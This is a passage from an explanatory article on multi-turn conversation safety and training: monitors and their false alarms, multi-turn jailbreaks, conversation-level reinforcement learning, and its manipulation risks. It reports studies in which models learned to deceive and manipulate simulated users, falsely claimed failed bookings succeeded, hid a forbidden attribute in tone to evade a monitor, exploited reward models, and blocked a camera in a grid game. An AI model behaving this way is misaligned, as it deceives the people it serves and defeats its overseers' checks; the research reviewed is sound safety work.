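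Length can also reveal whether a conversation is a gradual attack. In CoSafe, an older collection, every gradual attack has three user messages and every direct attack used for comparison has one, so a program can tell them apart perfectly just by counting messages. Mishra and colleagues therefore gave every conversation in their benchmark eight user messages and matched the harmful and harmless ones by topic.

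Rereading a conversation from the start after every turn takes much more computation than reading it once. With 20 turns of equal length, it means processing 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns instead of 20. Systems can store and reuse some of this work. Keeping a cumulative score avoids most of it, but may lose a detail that only later becomes important.

A monitor can also intervene before the model replies. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) introduces TrajSafe, which reads the conversation and its own earlier advice before each reply. It can then do nothing, or advise the chatbot to find out what the user intends, change what the reply covers, or refuse. The intermediate options matter because, according to the paper, aggressive intervention leads chatbots to refuse harmless requests.

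The bluntest option is to end the conversation, which Mishra and colleagues list as a common practice, usually after repeated violations. But a rule that counts violations won't stop harm that is split across turns, because no single turn is a violation. Ending the conversation also may cut off an innocent user in distress when she most needs it, and a determined user can start again with an empty history. Anthropic takes a milder approach with Claude Fable 5 by passing flagged requests to a less capable model.

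### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent turns. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an innocent 20-turn conversation at least once is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

To keep this below 1%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one turn in 2,000.

The problem is worse when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful, each conversation has 20 turns, and a filter catches 90 of the harmful ones. If the filter has a 1% false-alarm rate per turn, it also flags about 18,200 harmless conversations, so only about one in 200 flagged conversations is harmful. A monitor that caught the same 90 but wrongly flagged 1% of whole conversations would flag 999 harmless ones, and about one in 12 flagged conversations would be harmful.

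In practice, errors are not independent. A nurse who asks about drug doses may trigger the same filter several times in one conversation, while someone planning a holiday never triggers it. If all the errors fell in the same 1% of conversations, the share flagged would stay at 1% at any length. Clustering therefore lowers the share of conversations flagged, but the false alarms fall repeatedly on people whose work or health involves sensitive subjects. A whole-conversation monitor that gives a new verdict after every turn also has 20 chances to be wrong in a 20-turn conversation, although its errors should overlap because it reads much of the same text each time.

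*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested these errors on 587 innocent conversations chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones. A method for locating harmful turns wrongly flagged 731 of 3,683 user messages, or 19.8%. The conversations averaged about six user messages, so if errors were independent, roughly three-quarters of the conversations would contain at least one. A detector that judged whole conversations wrongly flagged 20.4% of them, though it should make fewer mistakes on ordinary chats. In another of the paper's tests, making a system more cautious about raising alarms reduced false alarms to 4.9% of innocent conversations, but the system then caught only 18.1% of unsafe ones.

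When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards for subjects such as cybersecurity sometimes triggered on real users' harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. The affected questions had included everyday ones about symptoms and lab results.

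### Are long conversations just more attempts?

Users trying to defeat a model's safeguards often succeed more easily over several turns than with a single message. Sceptics can reply that this is only because a longer conversation allows more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget.

Some evidence suggests that this isn't the complete explanation. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt at each harmful goal, either as a single message or as a conversation, and found that conversations exposed more failures. But a six-turn conversation counted as one attempt still contains six messages. The single messages also came from one automatic generator, and a better generator might narrow the gap.

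OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra separate the number of attempts from the length of each one. In the multi-turn tests, the model succeeds with a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. The results show how quickly the model's success rate falls as the number of attempts grows, but not how the conversation history within an attempt affects it.

A controlled comparison would give the same simulated user the same goals and number of messages, either in a single conversation or with each message starting a new one. In both conditions, the user could see every earlier reply and adapt to it, and the same judge would assess the results. If the single conversation produced more failures, the model's access to the history would be responsible, because the user would have had the same number of attempts and the same chance to learn from the replies. If the failure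 rates were equal, repeated attempts would be enough to explain an apparent decline in the model's standards.

Equal rates would mean something different when harm is split across requests, because the manager learns who made the complaint whether he asks his four questions in one conversation or in four. The judge must therefore assess all the replies together. Anthropic's external testers found that they could sometimes divide a harmful task into requests that the company's policy allows, although every success also depended on a second, weaker model. A monitor that checks only one conversation at a time can miss such cases, and linking conversations to catch them means keeping more information about users who have done nothing wrong.

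## What does training on whole conversations add?

Monitors are used to catch bad conversations after a model has been trained. Developers can also train the model on whole conversations instead of single replies. They can replace scores that ignore later turns with scores that include them, and replace training histories written by someone else with ones the model writes itself. Neither change directly addresses the remaining cause of failure, which is small error rates that add up over many turns.

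Most published methods make both changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Some of the papers include comparisons that partly separate the two effects.

### Judging the finished conversation

The most direct way to train on whole conversations is to ask which of two complete conversations is better. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) extended RLHF this way in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*. They argue that a rater often can't judge a turn, such as a clarifying question, without seeing how the conversation continues.

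Their main test has one small language model teach a topic to another over roughly ten turns. The student prefers a certain way of learning, such as class discussion, which the teacher isn't told about. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, judged which lesson was better. Multi-turn RLHF uses these judgements to train a reward model that scores a finished conversation. Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO) instead uses them to train a model that predicts which of two conversations the judge would prefer, and the policy then competes against itself. In theory, this leads to a policy whose conversations the judge likes at least as much as any other policy's.

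When the teacher model had three billion parameters, Gemini Ultra chose the lessons from multi-turn RLHF over those from single-turn training 82% of the time, and chose those from a variant of MTPO more than 90% of the time. When the teacher was about a quarter of that size, the figures were 55% and 72%. No people judged the lessons. The experiment shows that a model can learn to pursue a goal defined over a whole conversation, but not whether real students would learn more.

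One of the single-turn baselines also took later turns into account. For each pair of replies, Shani and colleagues continued the conversation from both and labelled the replies by comparing how the conversations ended. This method did no better than asking the judge to estimate a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, and multi-turn RLHF beat it 59% of the time. The researchers suggest that such labels go out of date as the policy changes. For example, a label for correcting the café owner will be too low if it was made when the model still backed down afterwards.

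### Two futures from one history

REFUEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, compares conversations that share a beginning:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The program picks one of these turns at random and returns to the history just before the model's reply. The model writes a new reply and continues to the end again.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
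4. The program adjusts the policy to favour the reply that led to the better ending, by an amount that depends on the difference in reward.
5. The updated model holds new conversations, and the process repeats.

Let *s* be the shared history, *y* and *y′* the two replies, and *r* and *r′* the final rewards. Write π₀ for the policy that held the conversations and π for the updated one. Step 4 chooses π to make the average square of this expression as small as possible:

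(1/η) · [ln(π(*y*|*s*)/π₀(*y*|*s*)) − ln(π(*y′*|*s*)/π₀(*y′*|*s*))] − (*r* − *r′*).

The number η controls how far the policy moves in one round.

The final reward varies randomly, but its average is the long-run value of the reply that led to it, so *r* − *r′* on average equals the difference between the two replies' long-run values. Minimising squared error makes the policy fit that average difference rather than any single noisy result.

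Suppose the café owner's adviser chooses its second reply by tossing a coin. If it corrected her at the first turn, its total is 2.2 or 1.3. If it agreed, its total is 1.6 or 1.4. The four equally likely differences are 0.6, 0.8, −0.3 and −0.1. Their average is 0.25, which is the difference between the two long-run values, 1.75 and 1.5. But agreeing scores higher in half of the comparisons, so the method needs many comparisons.

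The logarithms come from a trade-off between raising long-run value and staying close to the old policy. The best compromise multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(ηQ), where Q is the reply's long-run value, and then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaling factor is the same for every reply to a given history, so it cancels when we compare two replies. If η is 1 and the adviser was equally likely to correct or agree, and correcting has a Q 0.25 higher than agreeing, the chance of correcting rises to about 56%.

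Gao and colleagues prove that if the fitting errors are small, REFUEL does nearly as well as any policy whose conversations are covered by its training data. REFUEL does not deliberately search for strategies the model never uses.

### Own histories or a longer view?

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on prompts that mostly involve reasoning, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's in 500 test conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model. The first three rows are for REBEL, an earlier single-turn method with the same kind of formula.

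| Model wrote its own histories | Reward counts later turns | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Yes | No | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| No | Yes | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Yes (REFUEL) | Yes | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

On average, each change adds 2.7 points by itself, and the two together add 5.1. At the fifth turn, training on the model's own histories alone accounts for 9.4 of the 10.2 points REFUEL gains. This makes sense because by then the model is continuing four of its own replies and has no later turns to plan for. REFUEL does worse than the standard method at the first turn and better at every later one.

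Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Both changes also raised the average with two other training algorithms, but training on the model's own histories helped more with one, and taking later turns into account helped more with the other. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of taking later turns into account, because the two methods that ignore them train only on the last reply of each conversation, while the other two train on replies at every turn.

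A second experiment took the user's questions from existing conversations, so the model's replies couldn't change them. On the same set of prompts, the standard method won 70% of comparisons with the original model, using the model's own histories alone won 73%, and REFUEL won 80%. Counting later turns alone won only 34%, so that training made the model worse. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, all four methods were between 79% and 83%. Counting later turns alone therefore seems riskier than using the model's own histories alone.

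REFUEL's 8B model also beat Llama 3.1 70B at the fourth and fifth turns, though the larger model had the higher average, 61% to 57%. Both models are now old, so their overall ranking matters less than how their relative performance changed over the turns.

### Learning from logged outcomes

REFUEL needs a simulated user throughout training. Jiang and colleagues' method, now called IterPO, instead learns from records of finished conversations. A company deploys its model, records how each conversation ends, and labels every reply with the reward that eventually followed. It then trains a reward model to predict that label from the conversation so far and the reply, which gives an estimate of the reply's long-run value.

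The company then runs ordinary single-turn training with this estimate as the score. Jiang and colleagues use GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model writes several replies to the same history and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The company deploys the updated model, records new conversations, and repeats the process, so each new round trains on histories that the updated model helped produce. The method relies on the result that choosing replies with higher long-run value at every history leads to better conversations.

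The researchers tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks. Qwen 2.5 7B played both sides, but only one side learned, over four rounds of 400 conversations each. The model received a reward only when a deal closed, and the reward shrank by 10% for each turn it took. One baseline set the discount factor to zero, so a reply received a reward only if it led immediately to a deal. Both versions learned from their own conversations, so the difference between them mainly reflects the effect of counting rewards from later turns. The table shows the average discounted reward on new cases.

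| Task | Before training | Immediate reward | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Training on whole conversations made almost no difference when the task was selling an item, where the two sides negotiate a single price. It helped more in three of the four tasks with several things to trade. In some of these, the model learned without instruction to give up what mattered less to it in return for what mattered more. In the fourth, over camping supplies, a simpler method that learned only from whether a deal had closed scored highest, at 0.54.

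These rewards measure only the trained side's success, so a higher score may mean a worse deal for the other party. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, the ICLR 2026 version of the work, calls the method Iterative GRPO and tests it on conversations modelled on sales. The method also needs some early successes to learn from, because nearly every label is zero if the first model almost always fails to reach a deal.

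### Simulated futures and real users

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal for a few more turns. Each simulated conversation's score combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The reply's reward is the average score over several simulations.

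In one study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B for three tasks and compared it with the original model prompted to ask clarifying questions. Similarity to a target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale. The share of working programs rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of correct answers to hard maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. The relative gains average 18.5%, which sounds larger because the starting points were low. The interactivity rating rose much more, from 62 to 92 on the document task, but the training had rewarded interactivity directly.

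On the document task, the researchers also compared rewards that covered zero, one, two or three future turns. Including future turns produced better documents and more efficient conversations than applying the same reward immediately, and two turns gave the best balance between benefit and computation. Training the model on its own conversations seems to have had a smaller effect here. Adding it after training on ready-made conversations raised the three task scores by only 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 points, and part of that gain may come from the extra training.

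Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an assistant over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the trained model rose while ratings of the original fell. But some users complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from about 10%.

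Gains with a simulated user do not always carry over to people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a small model on conversations of up to five turns, varying only the simulated user. Language models that knew the user's aim scored each whole conversation. When an ordinary language model played the user, the trained assistant's rewards rose, but 283 human participants preferred it to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, participants preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

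On a benchmark built from real requests, the assistant trained with the better simulator outperformed the other most in creative writing, role-play and editing, but had no clear advantage in maths or programming. Suh and colleagues conclude that the training improved how the assistant engaged with users but hardly changed its ability to solve problems.

### Which reply earned the reward?

A single score for a conversation does not show which replies earned it. According to *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support, standard GRPO gives every turn the same credit. If a model makes one careless remark in an otherwise helpful conversation, training reinforces the remark along with the rest. Over many conversations the error should average out, but that takes a lot of data.

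Suppose a conversation's final score has a standard deviation of 0.3 for reasons unrelated to a particular reply, and a better reply would raise the score by 0.1. With one independent ending for each reply, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, which is about four times the effect. Averaging over 72 such pairs reduces the noise to 0.05, half the size of the effect.

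Several groups add information about single turns to reduce this noise:

- *EIBench* uses changes in the simulated user's emotional state after each reply.
- *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), on sales agents, combines a score for the session with rules about repetition, length and tone at each turn.
- *MIMESIS* (2026) turns a simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on single replies, which the model uses in training but doesn't see when it holds a conversation.

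Such signals make learning easier, but they can make the model short-sighted again. The café owner would probably feel better right after hearing that 40 customers are enough, so rewarding the model for improving her mood at each turn would encourage it to agree. *EIBench* still evaluates the finished model only by the final outcome, which would reveal the problem but not prevent it.

The amount of computation also grows with the length of the conversation. If a program branches at every turn of a *T*-turn conversation and continues each branch to the end, the model must write *T*(*T* + 1)/2 extra replies. That is 15 for five turns and 210 for twenty, and the simulated user must answer most of them. REFUEL branches at one random turn, which reduces the average to 3 extra replies for five turns and 10.5 for twenty. CollabLLM limits how many future turns it simulates, and IterPO replaces the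 simulated turns with a prediction, which may be wrong.

### When the reward model can't judge a conversation

REFUEL relies on an existing reward model to score whole conversations. Gao and colleagues assume that such models are accurate for whole conversations but not for single turns. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt their accuracy on whole conversations. Standard preference data consists mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer pairs that differ only in the last turn. A reward model trained on this data is therefore trained on few comparisons between conversations that differ throughout, as two REFUEL branches can.

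Their remedy is to generate pairs of conversations that differ over up to five turns, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both user and assistant. At every turn of the worse conversation, the assistant answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked. They added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model on the combined set. They then used it to pick the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra pairs. Accuracy on a standard benchmark that mostly tests single turns also rose, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

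The improvement is real but narrow. The same model wrote the extra conversations and judged the results, and the test covered only three turns. Answering the wrong question at every turn is also a cruder fault than gradually sliding into agreement. A reward model could learn to detect it without learning to detect when a sound position taken at turn two is gone by turn five.

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues reported the most recent evidence of what happens when the reward is flawed. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model released that February and more than four times the size of the models used for REFUEL and CollabLLM. It acted as a counsellor, with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash as the patient, and wrote up to four replies per conversation. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences.

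Although the reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, the policy still learned to exploit the reward model, and scores on MindEval, a benchmark of multi-turn counselling, eventually fell. The policy developed some of the same bad habits as in single-turn training, such as combining several questions into one or offering the patient a choice of two options.

Every reply was rewarded with the mean turn score, so this training does count later turns to some extent. An opening question gets a higher reward if it leads to better-scoring replies. But the score measures how much a psychologist would probably like each reply, not whether the patient ends up better off. Training on longer conversations does not add a conversation-level goal if the reward is only an average of turn scores. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for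 Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) also averages turn scores, but to train models that play the user.

Correcting the reward model's known faults didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs that targeted the habits they had found, but the policy then exploited mostly different ones. They got better results by having another language model look for new habits during training and penalise them as they appeared. This raised the average MindEval score late in single-turn training from 3.39 to 3.84, and it also kept scores high in multi-turn training. The penalties make a flawed reward harder to exploit, but they don't give the model a goal for the whole conversation.

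### Rare failures and short training conversations

Training on whole conversations can make errors less harmful, because a model trained on conversations that include its own mistakes can learn to repair them. It can only learn this if it makes mistakes often enough. If it fails at 1% of turns, about 96% of its four-turn training conversations contain no failure.

Longer conversations would include more failures, but each one would barely lower a reward based on the average turn. If a sound reply scores 1 and a failure scores 0, one failure lowers the average by 0.25 over four turns and by only 0.04 over 25. A reward based on the worst turn would fall from 1 to 0 in both cases, but it would make the model's score depend heavily on a single judgement that might be wrong.

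Some failures may appear only in long conversations. Five-turn training conversations would have given GPT-5.6 Terra no examples of the late collapses on stereotypes that the SPINE test found.

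## What are the risks of rewarding a model for where the conversation ends?

Training on whole conversations gives a reply credit for its later effects, including changes in the user. A model can raise its later scores by informing the user better, but also by making them easier to please. A model scored only on its present reply gains nothing from either, which is the main safety argument for short-sighted training.

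Suppose a man could have either of two conversations with a model about whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. In each, he first asks what the model thinks of the idea and then asks how to go about it. He rates each reply out of ten. The second reply is the same in both conversations.

| First reply | Rating at turn 1 | Effect on him | Rating at turn 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
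| Covers the benefits and the risks | 7 | Still unsure | 6 | 13 |
| Dwells on the benefits and omits the risks | 6 | Eager to invest | 9 | 15 |

A model trained on the current rating gives the balanced reply, which scores 7 against 6 for the one-sided reply, but a model trained on the total or on the last rating alone gives the one-sided reply. The three extra points at the second turn come entirely from the change in him.

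The same calculation of long-run value favoured correcting the café owner, whose later turns went better because she had the right figure. His go better because he has stopped thinking about the risks. The calculation only adds up scores, so it doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that training an AI system over a longer horizon (more steps) can make it worthwhile for the system to influence a user. In one example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third step on, when the system gains from having converted him.

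They also prove a general result for a user with two possible sets of preferences, where the system can switch him from the first to the second but not back. If the system can get a higher average rating after the switch than it ever could without it, influencing him becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. This is because any loss from making the switch happens once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

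### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

Making a model short-sighted is harder than it sounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied programs that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by learning to predict more accurately or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The researchers call the incentive to change inputs *hidden* if the program learns as though that incentive did not exist.

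This was tested with a simple game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. The agent was supposed to count only the present round, so it should never have cooperated. Cooperation here stands for giving up some reward now to shape what comes next.

Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed the test. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many of these learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward for each round had not changed. One reason is that the outer loop could select for results that took several rounds to appear.

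Agents sometimes learned to cooperate without an outer loop. In three of five runs, agents trained with Q-learning, another standard method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, although the method gave future rewards no weight. Each agent tended to repeat its previous move, so it was often cooperating when the reward for its earlier cooperation arrived, and Q-learning credited that reward to the current move.

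In a toy news recommender, the outer loop improved accuracy but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

The same thing could happen with chatbots. If a developer trains on single replies but keeps whichever version of the model brings the most users back, that selection is an outer loop with a long horizon.

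### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when users' ratings are its reward. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and used four settings:

- a therapy chatbot whose user wants encouragement for a harmful habit, such as gambling (one turn);
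- political questions from users with strong views (one turn);
- a booking assistant whose booking tool fails without the user seeing it (two turns);
- advice for someone unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking (two turns).

Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each training round, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged the habits, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

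The advice setting closely resembles the restaurant example. A simulated user who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and could then rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try the activity. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this link between harmful actions and later ratings is unrealistic.

In some versions of the therapy setting, most users gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background notes and to treat the rest properly. In another version, half the users rewarded harm, and the only clue to which half a user belonged to was whether they liked red or blue. The model learned to use that clue too. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model had to talk to users to find out which ones rewarded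 harm. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with those users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to improve the therapy chatbot, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training set. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they completely missed the model that targeted 2% of users.

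These experiments involved no real people, and the models are now old, although Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results. More recent work has tested finished models rather than the effect of training. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six frontier models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments, including negotiations. The models' rankings by how often they manipulated were nearly uncorrelated between environments, with an average correlation of 0.055. A developer therefore can't rule out manipulation by testing a model on only one kind of task.

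### Which outcome to reward

The risk also depends on which outcome is rewarded. Whether a program passes an independent test doesn't depend on what the user thinks of it. Most outcomes of a conversation do depend on the user, which gives a model ways to score well on them without helping.

| Rewarded outcome | What could raise it without helping the user |
|---|---|
| The user reports that the problem is solved | Convincing him that it is |
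| A sale | Leaving out a drawback of the product |
| Time spent talking | Dragging out the answer or encouraging attachment |
| A return visit | Making him feel he can't cope alone |
| His own judgement a year later | Changing the values he will judge by |

The sales assistant that Jiang and colleagues designed at Meta is a published example of the second kind. It suggests messages for a business's staff to send to customers. The reward is 1 when a customer says she will do what the business wants, such as buy something or share her contact details, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good for the customer. One who sensibly decides that she doesn't need a new kitchen counts the same as one who leaves in anger, and a purchase she later regrets counts in full. Staff can edit or reject every suggestion, which is a safeguard, but they also want the sale. In November 2025,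 Jiang and colleagues reported that they were experimenting with the assistant on live traffic.

Time spent talking is a poor measure of benefit. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. If such messages help keep people talking, rewarding a model for time spent would teach it to express romantic interest.

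Return visits are already a training goal for recommender systems. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines an ideal reward of 1 if the user comes back within a set period and 0 if not. In practice, it instead bases the reward on the "rabbit hole", its term for what the user does after opening a recommended item, such as further clicks and saves.

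In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded single chatbot replies using a signal they had chosen partly because it was linked to return visits. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and about 0.1% of replies get one. Users whose share of replies they hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

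In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving heart reactions a small weight in the reward raised their rate by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Replies became more bubbly, and because users often give hearts when saying goodbye, too much training on hearts also made the model add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This fault is much milder than those in the simulations, but it occurred with a reward based on real users' reactions.

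Engagement can also mean something closer to the user's own goal. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) defines it as the user's reaction after the conversation, as it relates to the conversation's purpose. The paper simulates possible continuations and trains the model to prefer replies that lead to stronger reactions. It tests this on emotional support and on persuading people to support good causes. The goal of the second task is to change the user's mind, so a higher score can't show whether the model did so fairly.

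A judgement made later, on reflection, may catch harms that an earlier one misses. The man would probably rate the one-sided advice lower after losing his savings. But Carroll and colleagues warn that judging everything by a person's final view leaves a system free to shape that view. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is truly content with the result. Judging by her original wishes instead would leave no room for her to change her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards and found that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

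### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

Short-sighted training has an obvious cost, since it would also stop the model from learning to ask a useful question or correct a mistake early. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some foresight without rewarding the model for outcomes. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In a conversation, it would work like this:

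1. The model reads the history and writes one reply.
2. An overseer scores the reply itself.
3. She also predicts how much the reply will help with the rest of the conversation, without seeing what happens next, and adds this as an approval score.
4. Training makes replies with a high combined score more likely. It never passes a later score back to an earlier reply.

For history *s* and reply *a*, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises *r*(*s*, *a*) plus the expected sum of later rewards. MONA maximises

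*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*),

where *A* is the overseer's approval. In the restaurant example, a careful overseer would give the one-sided reply little approval. But suppose she misses the problem and gives each opening 2 points. The balanced reply still wins, by 9 to 8, because the high rating at the second turn never reaches the first. The method can therefore prevent a manipulative plan that she would not have noticed.

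This protection applies to what Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step reward hacking*, where a model earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would be enough to earn it alone. They tested the protection in three settings, using the same score for each step under both kinds of training.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, thorough tests.

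In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.

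The third was a small grid game where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original researchers' data that the agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

### What MONA gives up

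The model can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. They propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, rather than for today's, where they think better monitoring is enough.

Training can also count rewards from only the next few steps and leave the overseer to judge later effects. In the grid game, a longer horizon made cheating more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the overseer's approval was unreliable.

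The approval must also come from a prediction rather than from what actually happens. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval, the model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Methods such as REFUEL and CollabLLM may carry the same risk, because they score a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce approval by safety, and they rate simulations in which the AI continues by itself as the second least safe, ahead of only ordinary reinforcement learning.

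They raise the same objection to *hindsight feedback*, a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to show raters the simulated consequences of a reply before they judge it. Hindsight could reduce sycophancy in single replies, because the rater would see the restaurant fail. But it would also reward a reply for setting up a later trick on the rater.

Human overseers can't score every reply in a large training run, so a developer would probably need a model to predict their approval. When Heath tried this in the grid game, the best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, so it probably just hadn't learned the task.

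Neither paper tests MONA in open dialogue. The two language-model tasks have two steps each and no user whose wishes could change. The longer task is a grid game. Farquhar and colleagues mention a turn of dialogue as a natural size for a step, but it is still unknown whether overseers can predict how a reply will affect a real person.

### When immediate approval rewards manipulation

Short-sighted training doesn't help if the manipulative reply also scores best now. In two of Williams and colleagues' four settings, which had only one turn, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits and agree with extreme political views. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also involved a reward for single replies. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve this kind of sycophancy. A model trained with MONA even has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful its current reply will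 be.

A longer horizon can sometimes reduce manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system scored only on the next click will always choose clickbait, while one scored over a longer period can learn to avoid it. This works only if the harm eventually lowers the score, so it would not help Alice, who stays satisfied.

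Little direct evidence shows that longer horizons make chatbots more manipulative in practice. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm over one or two, but their training was unstable at that length, so a better method might have found more. Flaws in the score also did damage at short horizons, as they did with the counselling model that Baldo and colleagues trained.

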